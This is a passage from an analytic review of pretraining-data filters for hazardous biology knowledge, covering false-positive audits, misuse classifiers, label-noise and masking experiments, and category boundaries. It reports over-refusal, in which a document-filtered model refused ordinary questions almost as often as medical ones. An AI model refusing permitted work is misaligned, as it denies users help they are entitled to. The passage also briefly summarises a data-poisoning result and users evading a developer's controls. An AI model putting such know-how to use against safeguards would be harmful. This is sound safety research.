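Somebody has to read the removed documents to find out what a threshold has taken out. O'Brien and colleagues printed twelve that their weak filter removed from the final-phase corpus, two chosen at random from each of six sources. One is a Wikipedia page about a 2020 college basketball tournament, which the organisers cancelled after the first day because of COVID-19. Others include a news report on oil prices during the Omicron wave, a programmer's question about protecting compiled code from reverse engineering, which does not mention disease, and a set of French translation exercises, one of them about monitoring droughts.

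The other eight concern biology or medicine. They include a review of whether infections cause Crohn's disease, a paper on hepatitis B, an encyclopedia entry on combining antibiotics and a magazine-style list of deadly viruses. The basketball page is obviously harmless, but deciding whether the hepatitis paper should have been removed would take an expert and a definition of hazardous knowledge.

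Four of the twelve sampled documents were irrelevant, but the share across all the removed text may differ, because most of the removed documents came from Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, and the sample gives it no more weight than the programmers' forum. The low threshold probably explains some of the mistakes. Judging by the shares removed at thresholds of 0.0105 and 0.5, about 59 percent of the documents that the weak filter removed from this corpus scored below 0.5. O'Brien and colleagues do not give the scores of the twelve documents, so it is unclear whether a higher threshold would have spared the basketball page.

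The researchers noticed that non-technical writing about the pandemic, including its economic and social effects, was a common source of false positives. Most documents removed from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were probably false positives too. Translation exercises may have confused the classifier because its training text was all in English. The researchers conclude that their filters "likely have high false-positive rates".

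The researchers did not measure accuracy on the real corpora because that would have taken too much labelling. They inferred from the fall in WMDP-Bio scores that recall was high enough, which is reasonable for the topics that the benchmark covers. They also expect the classifier's errors to be "a tractable engineering problem" and not an inherent limit of filtering. This seems right for the basketball page, since a few thousand correctly labelled news stories about COVID would probably teach a classifier to keep such pages. More examples would not settle whether the hepatitis paper should be removed unless the people labelling them agreed on where the category ends.

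### Anthropic's six classifiers

Chen and colleagues read samples that their classifier had flagged and found that these matched the hazardous information they wanted to remove, but they don't report the number of samples or an error rate. They also compared six ways of scoring a document, which provides more useful evidence.

| Method | How it scored a document | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned constitutional classifier | A small language model trained on labelled harmful and harmless text | Low enough to scan a corpus |
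| Prompted constitutional classifier | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written rules in its prompt | Too high to scan a corpus |
| Holdout loss, fine-tuned | Comparison of an ordinary model with one trained further on harmful documents | High |
| Holdout loss, prompted | The same comparison, with harmful documents placed in the second model's prompt | High |
| FastText | A simple classifier using words and pairs of neighbouring words | Far lower than the small language model |
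| Named-entity matching | Density of names from a list of hazardous terms | Lowest |

The holdout-loss methods compare how well two models predict a document. A model trained on many harmful documents should predict another one better than an ordinary model does, so a large gap between their predictions suggests that the document is harmful. The researchers also tried a second set of written rules for the prompted classifier that focused on a different aspect of weapons knowledge.

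On the synthetic test documents, the prompted classifier had the highest F1 score (0.96), followed by the fine-tuned classifier (0.94). Chen and colleagues left named-entity matching out of this test because that method was meant to catch only some kinds of harm.

They then filtered training data with the fine-tuned classifier alone, with named-entity matching alongside it, and with the prompted classifier as a second step. For each filter, they trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data. Named-entity matching brought no consistent improvement, perhaps because the fine-tuned classifier already caught most documents containing those names. Adding the prompted classifier, which had scored best on the synthetic test, eliminated the benefit of filtering, and scores on the hazardous questions rose slightly.

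Chen and colleagues suggested that the test documents were unrepresentative and that harm is difficult to specify in a prompt, but they tested neither explanation. The first cannot fully explain the result, because the fine-tuned classifier also did well on synthetic documents and then worked on real ones. The mismatch between synthetic and real documents would have to affect the prompted classifier more. The second step may also have mostly returned documents to the corpus. If the prompted classifier received only documents that the fine-tuned one had flagged, it could clear a hazardous document but never catch a missed one. That would explain why the filter achieved nothing, and the slight rise in scores could be due to chance.

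The researchers therefore chose the fine-tuned classifier alone. Filtering with it lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions from 33.7 to 30.8 percent (each ±0.4 points). At the same threshold, they found no significant drop in general knowledge, natural science, mathematics, code or prose, though the mathematics results were noisy across thresholds.

The drop is well outside the margin of error, but the model kept two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. The filter may have missed relevant documents, or the model may have worked out answers from ordinary science that the filter was not meant to remove. Either explanation fits the scores. A better classifier would help if the filter missed documents, but not if ordinary science is enough to answer the questions.

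### Earlier audits of web filters

Researchers were auditing filters that remove offensive and low-quality text several years before anyone published a filter for weapons knowledge. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a widely used corpus made from one month's crawl of the web. C4's makers had discarded every document containing any word on a blocklist of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep those words out of a search engine's suggestions.

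The blocklist cut the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, a loss of about 8 percent. It cut tokens by 21 percent, from 198 billion to 156 billion, because the removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist removed a similar share of documents and was also more likely to remove long ones.

Dodge and colleagues took a random 100,000 of the removed documents and used software to sort them into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31 percent of the documents, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine and health, or law and politics. The researchers also used a model trained on tweets to estimate each document's dialect. The blocklist had removed 42 percent of documents in African-American English and 32 percent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 percent of those in White-aligned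 English. The dialect labels are rough estimates, but errors in them seem unlikely to produce so large a gap by themselves.

A classifier can make similar mistakes. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) filtered C4 with Perspective API, a commercial service that estimates how likely readers are to find a text toxic. Only 0.6 percent of C4's documents scored 0.5 or more, but filtering at a threshold of 0.2 removed 15 percent of the corpus, 0.1 removed 43 percent, and 0.05 removed 78 percent.

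Welbl and colleagues then compared how well models trained on the filtered and unfiltered corpora predicted different kinds of text. Filtering made prediction worse for every kind, but the loss was larger for text about actresses than about actors, and larger for tweets in African-American English than in White-aligned English. After strong filtering, Perspective API still scored some of the models' outputs as very likely to be toxic, but human raters judged most of these not toxic. Of the most strongly filtered model's outputs that scored above 0.5, 30.2 percent contained the word "gay". Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, traced failures like these to spurious correlations in the labelled datasets, where some words often occur in text labelled toxic but don't make it toxic.

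Quality filters also learn from a small set of examples, although they do not screen for harm. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to give higher scores to web pages that resembled Wikipedia, books and popular links. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas scored higher. Each effect was modest (a doubling of local home values went with a score about one percentage point higher), and all the factors together explained only 14 percent of the variation between schools.

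Other tests by Gururangan and colleagues are more relevant to hazard filters. The rebuilt classifier reached an F1 of about 0.90 on held-out text from the sources it had learned from, but it gave similar scores to articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets. When they ran it on 12,100 English-proficiency essays, the question a student had answered predicted the classifier's score far better than the essay's grade did. Essays about advertising scored very high, and essays about travelling in groups scored low. The classifier had learned which subjects the reference texts cover. The high F1 did not reveal this because the held-out text came from the same sources and had the same mix of subjects.

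Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, tested ten quality and language filters on pages from 10.3 million websites. They too found that some quality classifiers behaved like topic filters. Hand-written rules also affected topics unevenly. One set removed 47 percent of the pages from sites about women's fashion and 19 percent of those from sites about law. Many of the fashion and shopping pages consisted mostly of product names and specifications, so the rules may have removed pages more for the layout of their text than for their subject.

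### Recent audits

*What Are They Filtering Out?* tests seven filters on samples of web text that mention named people. One filter, a list of sexual words, removed 4.2 percent of the mentions of Western women and 2.3 percent of those of Western men. A profanity classifier removed 0.89 and 0.21 percent, respectively. The most common job among the Western women whose mentions were removed was pornographic actor, so some of the gap reflects sexual content that the filters' makers meant to remove.

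The filters also differed in what they flagged as harmful. One toxicity classifier flagged only 35.8 percent of the sentences that another had flagged. A quality filter trained on popular web links kept 69.3 percent of the sentences that the harm filters had flagged, compared with 55 percent of all sentences.

A follow-up audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), tested four pretraining filters and three guardrails, which are models that screen a chatbot's conversations. It also had two linguistics students read 500 sentences and decide whether to remove each one, with space to describe the harms of keeping and removing it. The students would have kept 88.5 percent of the sentences that a filter had flagged.

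This figure is not a false-positive rate for web filters, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and such sentences are likely to be harder than most. The students agreed with each other on 85 percent of their decisions, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.46. Asking them about the downsides of removal may also have made them more willing to keep text than asking about toxicity alone. The result is still fairly strong evidence that these filters and ordinary readers apply different standards, though the size of the gap depends on the sample.

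In the audit, the list of sexual words flagged 76.8 percent of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5 percent of those mentioning cisgender people, counting only sentences that at least one filter had already flagged. These percentages therefore do not show how much of all writing about transgender people a filter would remove.

### Does the lesson carry over to science?

A biology filter has no obvious counterpart to the groups that lost text in these audits, but it can make the same kind of error. When a word is common in the examples labelled harmful but also appears in much harmless writing, a classifier trained on too little of that writing can mistake it for harmful text. The word "gay" caused this error in the toxicity filters. References to COVID seem to have caused it in O'Brien and colleagues' filter, which would explain why it flagged the basketball tournament and the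 oil report.

General filters removed some medical text. C4's blocklist removed whole groups of documents on science and health. In the 2026 audit, the students marked 76 sentences as practical information worth keeping. A toxicity classifier had flagged one of these sentences, which described how doctors examine warts. An annotator objected that removing it would lose health information for people with warts.

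A hazard filter probably removes more text by people who write about infectious disease, including public health workers and virologists, than by any other group. Researchers in countries where such diseases are common might have more of their text removed than others, but this is a guess. O'Brien and colleagues break down their removed documents by source, but not by field or author's country.

Scientific text is also harder to audit. Two students could decide whether a sentence about warts was offensive, but they could not have judged the hepatitis paper. Non-specialist auditors would notice obvious errors but miss serious ones, such as the removal of a useful paper on viral vectors that looks alarming to anyone outside the field. Experts would catch more of these, but Greene and colleagues found that experienced reviewers disagreed with one another, so two expert audits of the same text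 might well report different error rates.

### Misuse classifiers in real use

Developers also run classifiers on people's conversations with finished models, which has produced some evidence about errors in real use. Anthropic built one to detect worrying conversations about nuclear weapons with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy. The NNSA supplied a list of signs that separate these conversations from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic then generated hundreds of synthetic test prompts, and the NNSA checked that the classifier's scores matched the intended labels.

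The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 percent. Those figures imply that roughly 73 percent of the test prompts were concerning. In real use almost none are, so the classifier has far more chances to flag a harmless conversation by mistake than it had in the test.

After Anthropic began running the classifier on a share of Claude's traffic, events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, and the classifier wrongly flagged conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic concluded that real conversations are often ambiguous in ways that synthetic data does not capture well. It corrected the mistakes with a second system that summarises several flagged conversations together, which gave enough context to recognise them as harmless. The company considers the classifier a success, partly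 because it caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic did not publish a false-positive rate for real traffic.

A pretraining filter has less context. It usually classifies a news story about a nuclear crisis based on that story alone, and nobody complains when it makes a mistake.

Less has been published about the false positives of chemical and biological classifiers. The nearest figure is the small rise in refusals that Sharma and colleagues measured for their chemical weapons classifiers, but it does not show which harmless requests the classifiers blocked. Reading the flagged conversations may not identify the false positives either. McPhillips (2026) reported for CNN, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, that Anthropic found about 35 potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days of activity. The users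 in its five case studies were working scientists, some of whom had evaded the company's controls. Anthropic still could not be certain whether the people behind the activity intended harm or were doing legitimate research, so it cannot say how many of the 35 were false positives.

### Why missed documents are harder to count

Estimating precision takes relatively little work. If an auditor reads 500 removed documents and 100 are hazardous, precision is about 20 percent, give or take four points. An auditor who reads 500 retained documents may find no hazardous ones, because any that exist are scattered through a vastly larger set.

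Finding nothing still provides some information. If a share p of the retained documents is hazardous, the chance that a random sample of 3,000 contains none is:

(1 − p)^3,000

If 0.1 percent of the documents were hazardous, a random sample of 3,000 would contain no hazardous documents about 5 percent of the time. A larger share would make such a sample less likely, so 0.1 percent is the 95 percent upper limit. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist passed about 375 million documents in the main-phase corpus without further checks. Finding no hazardous documents in a sample of 3,000 would therefore be compatible with up to about 375,000 in the full set. To bring the limit down to 37,500, the auditor would have to read 30,000 documents and again find none. At five minutes each, that is 2,500 hours of expert time.

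Whether 375,000 is a lot depends on how many hazardous documents the filter caught. Based on Llama's labels, about 11 percent of the flagged web pages contained proxy knowledge. If the same share held for everything the blocklist removed, the blocklist caught about 3.9 million such documents, and recall would be at least 91 percent. Under a much narrower definition, the blocklist might have caught only 100,000. Given the same empty sample, recall could then be as low as 21 percent.

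The calculation also assumes that the auditor classifies every document correctly. If the auditor misses one in five hazardous documents, the limit rises to 0.125 percent, or about 470,000 documents. An auditor who wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless documents would flag about 60 of the 3,000, and someone else would have to reread those to find out whether any were actually hazardous.

The same arithmetic applies to the nuclear classifier, which flagged no harmless prompts in testing. If Anthropic used 300 prompts, about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags up to 3.7 percent of harmless prompts could pass all 80. At 3.7 percent, it would wrongly flag 37,000 of every million harmless conversations.

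### Sampling by score

An auditor can find more of the missed documents by dividing the retained text into bands by classifier score and reading more from the higher bands. The auditor then weights each band's result by the band's size. In this invented example, the auditor reads 3,000 of 375 million retained documents.

| Score band | Documents | Read | Hazardous | Estimated total | 95% upper limit |
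|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Just below the threshold | 1 million | 1,000 | 50 | 50,000 | 63,000 |
| Middle | 24 million | 1,000 | 2 | 48,000 | 151,000 |
| Lowest | 350 million | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1 million |

A simple random sample of the same size would most likely have contained one hazardous document or none. The banded sample contains 52, enough to show what kind of text the filter misses. It also shows how much hazardous text a lower threshold would catch and how many harmless documents it would also remove.

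The lowest band remains hard to audit, because reading only 1,000 of its documents cannot rule out a million hazardous ones. If the seed set contained no examples of some dangerous technique, documents about it would probably score low and fall in this band, so an auditor who read only the documents just below the threshold would miss them. In O'Brien and colleagues' two-stage filter, the 375 million documents have no scores, so the auditor would first have to run the classifier on them.

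Welbl and colleagues used a version of this method on their models' outputs. High toxicity scores were rare, so they oversampled high-scoring outputs for people to rate and then weighted the ratings to compensate. Without such weighting, results from an audit that favours unusual cases, such as the 88.5 percent from the 2026 audit, apply only to the audited sample.

Auditors can also search the lowest band with a different classifier. Stranisci and colleagues ran the three guardrails on 257,210 sentences that none of the four filters had flagged. Each guardrail classified between 3,921 and 10,800 of them as unsafe. Of the unsafe verdicts from Meta's Llama-Guard, 6.7 percent concerned weapons capable of mass harm, which the four filters were not built to detect. A second classifier also produces false positives, so the sentences it flags still need to be checked. It is also a poor check if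 it was trained on the same seed set as the first.

### Who can check the developer's work

Dodge and colleagues made C4 unusually easy to audit by publishing the text before filtering, the text with every filter except the blocklist applied, and the final corpus. Anyone could compare the last two to see what the blocklist had removed.

O'Brien and colleagues withheld, "in an abundance of caution", the documents they removed, so outsiders can judge the false positives only from the twelve printed examples and a breakdown by source. A filter that gathers hazardous documents more effectively strengthens the case for keeping them private, which makes it harder for outsiders to confirm that the filter is good.

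Lucy and colleagues found that developers sometimes described even their quality filters, which involve no such danger, too vaguely to replicate or not at all. Danger therefore cannot be the only reason developers disclose so little. A developer could, for example, publish the harmless documents from a random sample of those removed, along with the number held back. This would reveal most false positives without releasing anything hazardous, although outsiders would have to trust the developer's judgement about which documents were harmless.

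Vetted reviewers could see more, but restrictions on both sides can narrow a review, as they did for the nuclear classifier. The NNSA could not share classified information with Anthropic, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so the two used synthetic prompts. The classifier raised no false alarms on the test data that the government's specialists checked, and Anthropic later found mistaken flags in conversations that it had to keep private. Privacy should be less of an obstacle for a training corpus taken mostly from the public web, but classified knowledge would still be one, because a reviewer who recognised a dangerous document might not be allowed to explain why it was dangerous.

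## What labelling errors and category boundaries do to the trained model

Auditors can count the documents that a filter wrongly kept or removed, but the count doesn't show how much a model learns from the wrongly kept documents or loses without the wrongly removed ones. To measure this, researchers deliberately change the labels or the category, train a model on each version of the corpus and compare the results. Because this is expensive, most of the models are small, and researchers often use a harmless subject, such as Spanish or medicine, in place of hazardous knowledge.

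### A filter that misses a few documents

Shilov and colleagues tried to train a model that knew English but not Spanish. They used a language model to translate all of TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories in English, into Spanish. Each story was clearly in one language or the other, so the researchers knew every correct label and could add errors in exact amounts.

Researchers mixed a chosen share of the Spanish stories into the text to be kept, as if a classifier had missed them. They then trained models with 64 million parameters and measured each one's loss on Spanish, which is how badly it predicts Spanish text. A high loss meant that the filter had worked. Before measuring, they adjusted each model's outputs so that it would not score badly merely because it gave Spanish words almost no probability.

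The loss on Spanish dropped quickly when the filter missed even a few of the stories. The model learns from the text that gets through, even if it is a small share of the category. The Spanish stories came to about 718 million tokens, so a filter with 99 percent recall let through about 7 million. If 0.1 percent of a 10-trillion-token corpus were hazardous, a filter with the same recall would leave 100 million hazardous tokens.

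A model can probably learn Spanish more easily than hazardous knowledge from documents that the labelling missed. Spanish stories share grammar and common words, whereas a paper on one laboratory technique may not help the model learn another. The experiment is therefore a better guide to broad subjects, in which documents repeat one another, than to rare technical details.

### Selective gradient masking

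Shilov and colleagues used the bilingual stories to test selective gradient masking, their alternative to filtering. The method confines unwanted knowledge to a few set-aside parameters by treating three groups of documents differently during training. In the bilingual model, these parameters were one of 32 attention heads (components that relate words to one another) and 64 of 2,048 hidden units in each layer.

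| Group | What happens during training |
|---|---|
| Confidently labelled as unwanted | The whole model reads the document, but only the set-aside parameters change |
| Confidently labelled as safe | The set-aside parameters are switched off, and the others learn to work without them |
| Uncertain | Training proceeds normally, and any parameter can change |

After training, the researchers zeroed the set-aside parameters. A missed Spanish story would be in the third group, so it could change any part of the model, but it mostly changed the set-aside parameters. The labelled Spanish stories had already taught those parameters to handle Spanish, and further Spanish text tended to reinforce them. The researchers confirmed this by comparing how strongly each kind of text changed each set of parameters.

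They also measured how much Spanish leaked into the rest of the model. When the labels missed 20 percent of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, the finished model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. That is a leakage rate of about 0.7 percent. In the 64-million-parameter model, the rate stayed at or below 2 percent even when the labels missed 40 percent of the Spanish text.

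Masking takes more computing than filtering to reach the same level of English. When the classifier missed 1 percent of the Spanish text, the masked model finished training about as good at English as the filtered model was 80 percent of the way through. The researchers then varied both kinds of labelling error across their full range. Masking removed more Spanish than filtering at most error rates, but filtering could match it when recall was perfect. Masking reduced the model's English most when the classifier was good, so it suits developers who expect their labels to be poor.

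The third group seems suited to documents like the vaccine article, since nobody has to label them hazardous or harmless. But the experiments did not test it with such documents. In the bilingual test it held a random 75 percent of the English stories as well as the missed Spanish ones, and in a later test on Wikipedia it held a random 90 percent of the articles not labelled as biology. The results show what happens to documents with missing labels, but it is less clear what would happen to a document that is half about a hazard.

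The models were also tiny. The largest had 254 million parameters, too few for a meaningful score on WMDP, so the researchers measured only how well the models predicted text. They describe the work as a proof of concept.

### Do larger models need more accurate filters?

Shilov and colleagues argue that a few missed documents might be enough to teach a larger model something dangerous, because larger models learn more from each example. They also rely on a study by Souly and colleagues of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in a corpus to change how a model behaves. The number of planted documents required apparently stays about the same as models grow. If missed documents worked in the same way and a developer's corpus became ten times larger, missed documents would have to make up a tenth as large a share of it to keep the risk the same.

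Applying the poisoning result to filters is an extrapolation, because an attacker writes every planted document to teach the same behaviour, while the documents a filter misses are ordinary papers and web pages that may each contain a different fact. Changing one behaviour is also probably easier than teaching a model enough biology to help with a weapon. The bilingual experiment does not show whether the result applies to filters, because Shilov and colleagues defined leakage so that filtering scores 100 percent at every model size. Their finding that leakage falls in larger models therefore applies only to masking.

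In other experiments, which seem to contradict these results, Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on data from which they had filtered medical text. Filtering had a larger effect on the larger models, measured against unfiltered models of the same size. The filtered models still got better at medicine as they grew, but more slowly than the unfiltered ones. A filtered model can therefore become more useful to an attacker even as it falls further behind the unfiltered one, because the danger depends on the knowledge it contains and not on the size of that difference.

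Rathi and Radford suggest that the trend might reverse in much larger models, which could learn a dangerous ability from the few examples that filtering misses. Nobody has published a test of this on a model near the size of the leading commercial ones.

### Flipping labels at random

Rathi and Radford also made their own filter worse on purpose. Their best classifier agreed with their feature-based labels on 89 percent of tokens, an error rate of 11 percent. They reversed a random share r of its decisions, so that some medical tokens stayed in the training data and some harmless ones did not. A flip makes a right decision wrong but also makes a wrong one right, so the new error rate is:

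error = 0.89 × r + 0.11 × (1 − r)

A flip rate of 10 percent raises the error rate to about 19 percent, and a flip rate of 20 percent raises it to about 27 percent.

They then trained models of up to 521 million parameters at each noise level. Even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective when the rate was low, but further increases mattered less once it was high. Rathi and Radford describe the relationship as a power law. If it holds exactly, each doubling of the error rate weakens the filter by the same factor, whether from 11 to 22 percent or from 22 to 44 percent. Removing a few more errors therefore helps a developer with a fairly good classifier more than one with a poor classifier.

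Real errors are rarely this random. A random flip lets through isolated words from a medical article, which may teach a model little, but a real filter may miss a whole article, or every article on some topic. Two filters with the same error rate could therefore have quite different effects, and the flipping experiment probably understates the harm from clustered mistakes.

### Removing more text to make up for errors

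Rathi and Radford think a low threshold and a larger model can make up for a poor classifier. They reason that a filter with a low threshold removes nearly all the medical text but leaves some ordinary biology, and that a large enough model can learn biology from what is left.

The experiments partly support this. As models grew, the ones trained on more heavily filtered text came closer to the goal of poor medical knowledge and good general knowledge. But a developer who chose heavier filtering would still have to accept a model that knows less biology, pay for more training, or both.

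They varied the threshold only for their best classifier, without adding the random flips, so they did not show that a low threshold makes up for a very poor classifier. A low threshold should help if the classifier gives most hazardous text at least a middling score. It would not help with a topic that the seed set had wrongly labelled harmless, because a threshold low enough to catch that topic would also remove a lot of ordinary text.

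There is also some tension in the argument, because a model that can learn biology from the fragments a filter leaves behind might learn medicine the same way. Rathi and Radford rely on the filter to leave far fewer medical fragments than biological ones, which again depends on the labels.

### Removing tokens instead of documents

Rathi and Radford compared document filtering with two ways of filtering individual tokens. In loss masking, the model reads the medical words but does not learn to predict them. This keeps sentences readable but may still let the model learn something about medicine. The second method, removal, prevents this by replacing each medical word with a placeholder, but it leaves gaps in the text.

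Short passages can affect what a model learns. OpenAI's GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from phrases quoted in a few of its English training documents. To remove the French, a document filter would have had to discard those documents entirely.

For the same damage to medicine, the token filters consistently damaged biology less than the document filters. Removing tokens set back the largest model's learning of medicine 7,000-fold, measured in computation, while removing documents set it back only about 30-fold.

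That comparison favours token filtering because it uses the models' loss, which token filtering acts on directly. The difference was much smaller on two medical exams, where models trained with either kind of filter scored close to random guessing. But on open-ended health questions, the token-filtered models again did clearly worse, giving at most a tenth as many correct answers as the unfiltered model.

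The choice between removing tokens and removing whole documents also affected how well the models could later learn to refuse. Rathi and Radford trained each model to refuse medical questions but answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. The model trained on document-filtered text refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

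A token filter could hide the sentences in the vaccine article about growing the virus and keep those about prices and supply, but somebody would still have to decide which sentences were hazardous. It may also be hard to train a filtered model to make finer distinctions later. The filtered models distinguished medical text from other text nearly as well as the unfiltered one, but they were worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A developer who filtered out all of virology might have similar trouble getting the model to treat vaccines differently from weapons.

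### Moving the boundary in *Deep Ignorance*

Even with perfect labels, someone has to decide how broad the category should be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to work better against broad areas of knowledge than against narrower behaviours, but broad categories contain more of what legitimate users need.

O'Brien and colleagues tested two boundaries in each phase of training, a wider one set by the blocklist alone and a narrower one set by the blocklist and classifier together. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the unfiltered model and of the four combinations. The "hard set" is the 868 WMDP-Bio questions that models could not easily guess, and in the "separate answers" version the model judges each answer without seeing the others. Random guessing scores 25 percent on both.

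| Main phase | Final phase | Hard set | Separate answers | MMLU | LAMBADA | General average |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No filter | No filter | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 47.1 | 56.1 |
| Blocklist alone | Blocklist alone | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 47.3 | 55.5 |
| Blocklist alone | Both stages | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 54.1 | 57.9 |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 51.8 | 57.4 |
| Both stages | Blocklist alone | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 | 48.9 | 56.2 |

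All four filters worked, and the differences between them are too small to interpret with confidence. With 868 questions, a score of 35 percent has a standard error of about 1.6 points. O'Brien and colleagues also report slightly different scores for the same models in different parts of the paper (43.2 and 43.6 percent for the unfiltered model), so a gap of a point or two could easily be noise.

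The documents that the classifier returned to the training data therefore made little difference to the WMDP-Bio scores. They may have been mostly harmless, as the classifier judged, in which case the narrower boundary is clearly better. But the benchmark may also be too coarse to detect what the model learned from some of them. Developers can use it to show that filtering works, but it is little help in choosing between these boundaries.

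Three of the four filtered models have a higher average on the general tests than the unfiltered one, but this is weak evidence that filtering improved them. Most of the increase comes from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and LAMBADA scores can change a lot for unrelated reasons. In a separate check, O'Brien and colleagues gave two of their models some extra training on multiple-choice questions, and those models' LAMBADA scores rose by 8 and 10 points. On the other three tests, the unfiltered model averages 59.0 percent and the filtered ones average between 58.3 and 59.2 percent.

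Using the blocklist alone in the final phase may have slightly lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects. Two models were trained this way, with different filters in the main phase, and both scored 1.7 points below the unfiltered model. The final phase contained many academic papers, so a crude filter may do more harm there. When O'Brien and colleagues used the classifier in the final phase, they also replaced the removed documents with ones that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had passed, to keep the amount of scientific text about the same. Those replacements may have protected the scores as much as the classifier's narrower boundary did.

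Every filtered model still scored well above blind guessing on the hard set, which could again reflect either documents the filter missed or knowledge of ordinary biology. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes it as unresolved whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from harmless data that passed a filter. If they can, widening the category boundary would reduce those capabilities only by removing ordinary science from the training data.

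### Removing biology with or without its neighbours

Shilov and colleagues varied the boundary much more. They trained 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia and used Wikipedia's own topic-sorting software to label each article with its highest-scoring topic. Their weak filter removed the articles labelled biology, which held 3.7 percent of the tokens. Their strict filter also removed articles labelled medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment, because those were the most likely to contain some biology.

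They converted each model's loss into an amount of computation. Having trained unfiltered models of four sizes, they fitted a curve linking loss to the computation C used in training:

loss = α × C^(−β)

Here α and β are constants estimated for each group of topics. The curve shows how much computation an unfiltered model would need to reach a filtered model's loss. If the unfiltered model would need only 5 percent of the computation used to train the filtered one, the filter's penalty is 95 percent. A negative penalty means the filtered model did better than the unfiltered one.

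| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Weak filter (biology only) | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter (biology and its neighbours) | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The strict filter, which used the wider category, removed little more biology than the weak one. Measured in computation, it reduced the model's remaining knowledge of the subject from 5 to 4 percent of the original amount, but raised the penalty on neighbouring subjects from 7 to 67 percent. A developer would need to place a high value on removing slightly more biology knowledge to justify the wider category. The weak filter, which removed only biology articles, still made the model somewhat worse at medicine, chemistry and environmental science. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* asks whether filtering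 one domain can substantially affect abilities in another, and these results suggest that it can, at least in small models and closely related subjects.

The category boundary was also a problem for gradient masking. The masked model was trained on every article on medicine and chemistry, and the labels marked only biology as unwanted, but it still incurred a 38 percent penalty on the neighbouring subjects. Some of what it learned about medicine was apparently stored in the parameters that the researchers later switched off. Shilov and colleagues rate masking above both filters because it removed more biology knowledge for any given level of performance elsewhere. That ranking is fair for the overall trade-off, but a hospital choosing between the finished models would probably prefer the one with the weak filter.

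The researchers repeated the comparison with military topics as the target and found a similar pattern. Both targets were common, and the researchers acknowledge that biology's 3.7 percent is probably a larger share than genuinely hazardous text has in a real corpus. Targeting a narrower category might do less damage to neighbouring topics, but its boundary would also be harder to label.

### When the category and the lost ability do not match

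The most detailed test of category boundaries used protein language models, which learn to fill in missing amino acids in the chain that makes up a protein, much as other language models learn to predict words. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data from which they had removed nested categories of viral protein.

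| Category removed | Sequences removed | Share of the data |
|---|---:|---:|
| Viral proteins and similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |
| All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| Proteins from virus families that infect eukaryotes (such as animals, plants and fungi) | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| Proteins from virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |

Two narrower categories, viral pathogens of concern and influenza A, served only to divide up the test proteins. The labels came from scientific databases and from official lists, including the Australia Group's list of pathogens, so nobody had to judge each sequence. The researchers still had to match nine listed entries by hand, delete one false match, and add three viruses that cause human disease but had no human host on record. The two host categories were also rather coarse, because a whole family counted as human-infecting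 if any of its members infected people.

Removing all viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting them, and the effect grew with model size. Predictions for non-viral proteins hardly changed. The damage was very uneven, as the next table shows for the 650-million-parameter model. Loss is in nats, and an increase of 0.1 means that the model gives the correct amino acid about 10 percent less probability on average.

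| Test proteins | Number tested | Increase in loss | Share of total increase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Viruses of bacteria, and unclassified viruses | 1,462 | 0.029 | 6.5% |
| Other viruses of eukaryotes | 1,472 | 0.027 | 6.2% |
| Other human-infecting viruses | 1,461 | 0.361 | 81.6% |
| Pathogens of concern | 493 | 0.070 | 5.3% |
| Influenza A | 273 | 0.008 | 0.3% |

The filter reduced the probability that the model gave to the correct amino acid by about 30 percent for human-infecting viruses that were not on the lists of concern, about 7 percent for the pathogens of concern, and less than 1 percent for influenza A. It therefore had the least effect on some of the viruses that would most worry a biosecurity official.

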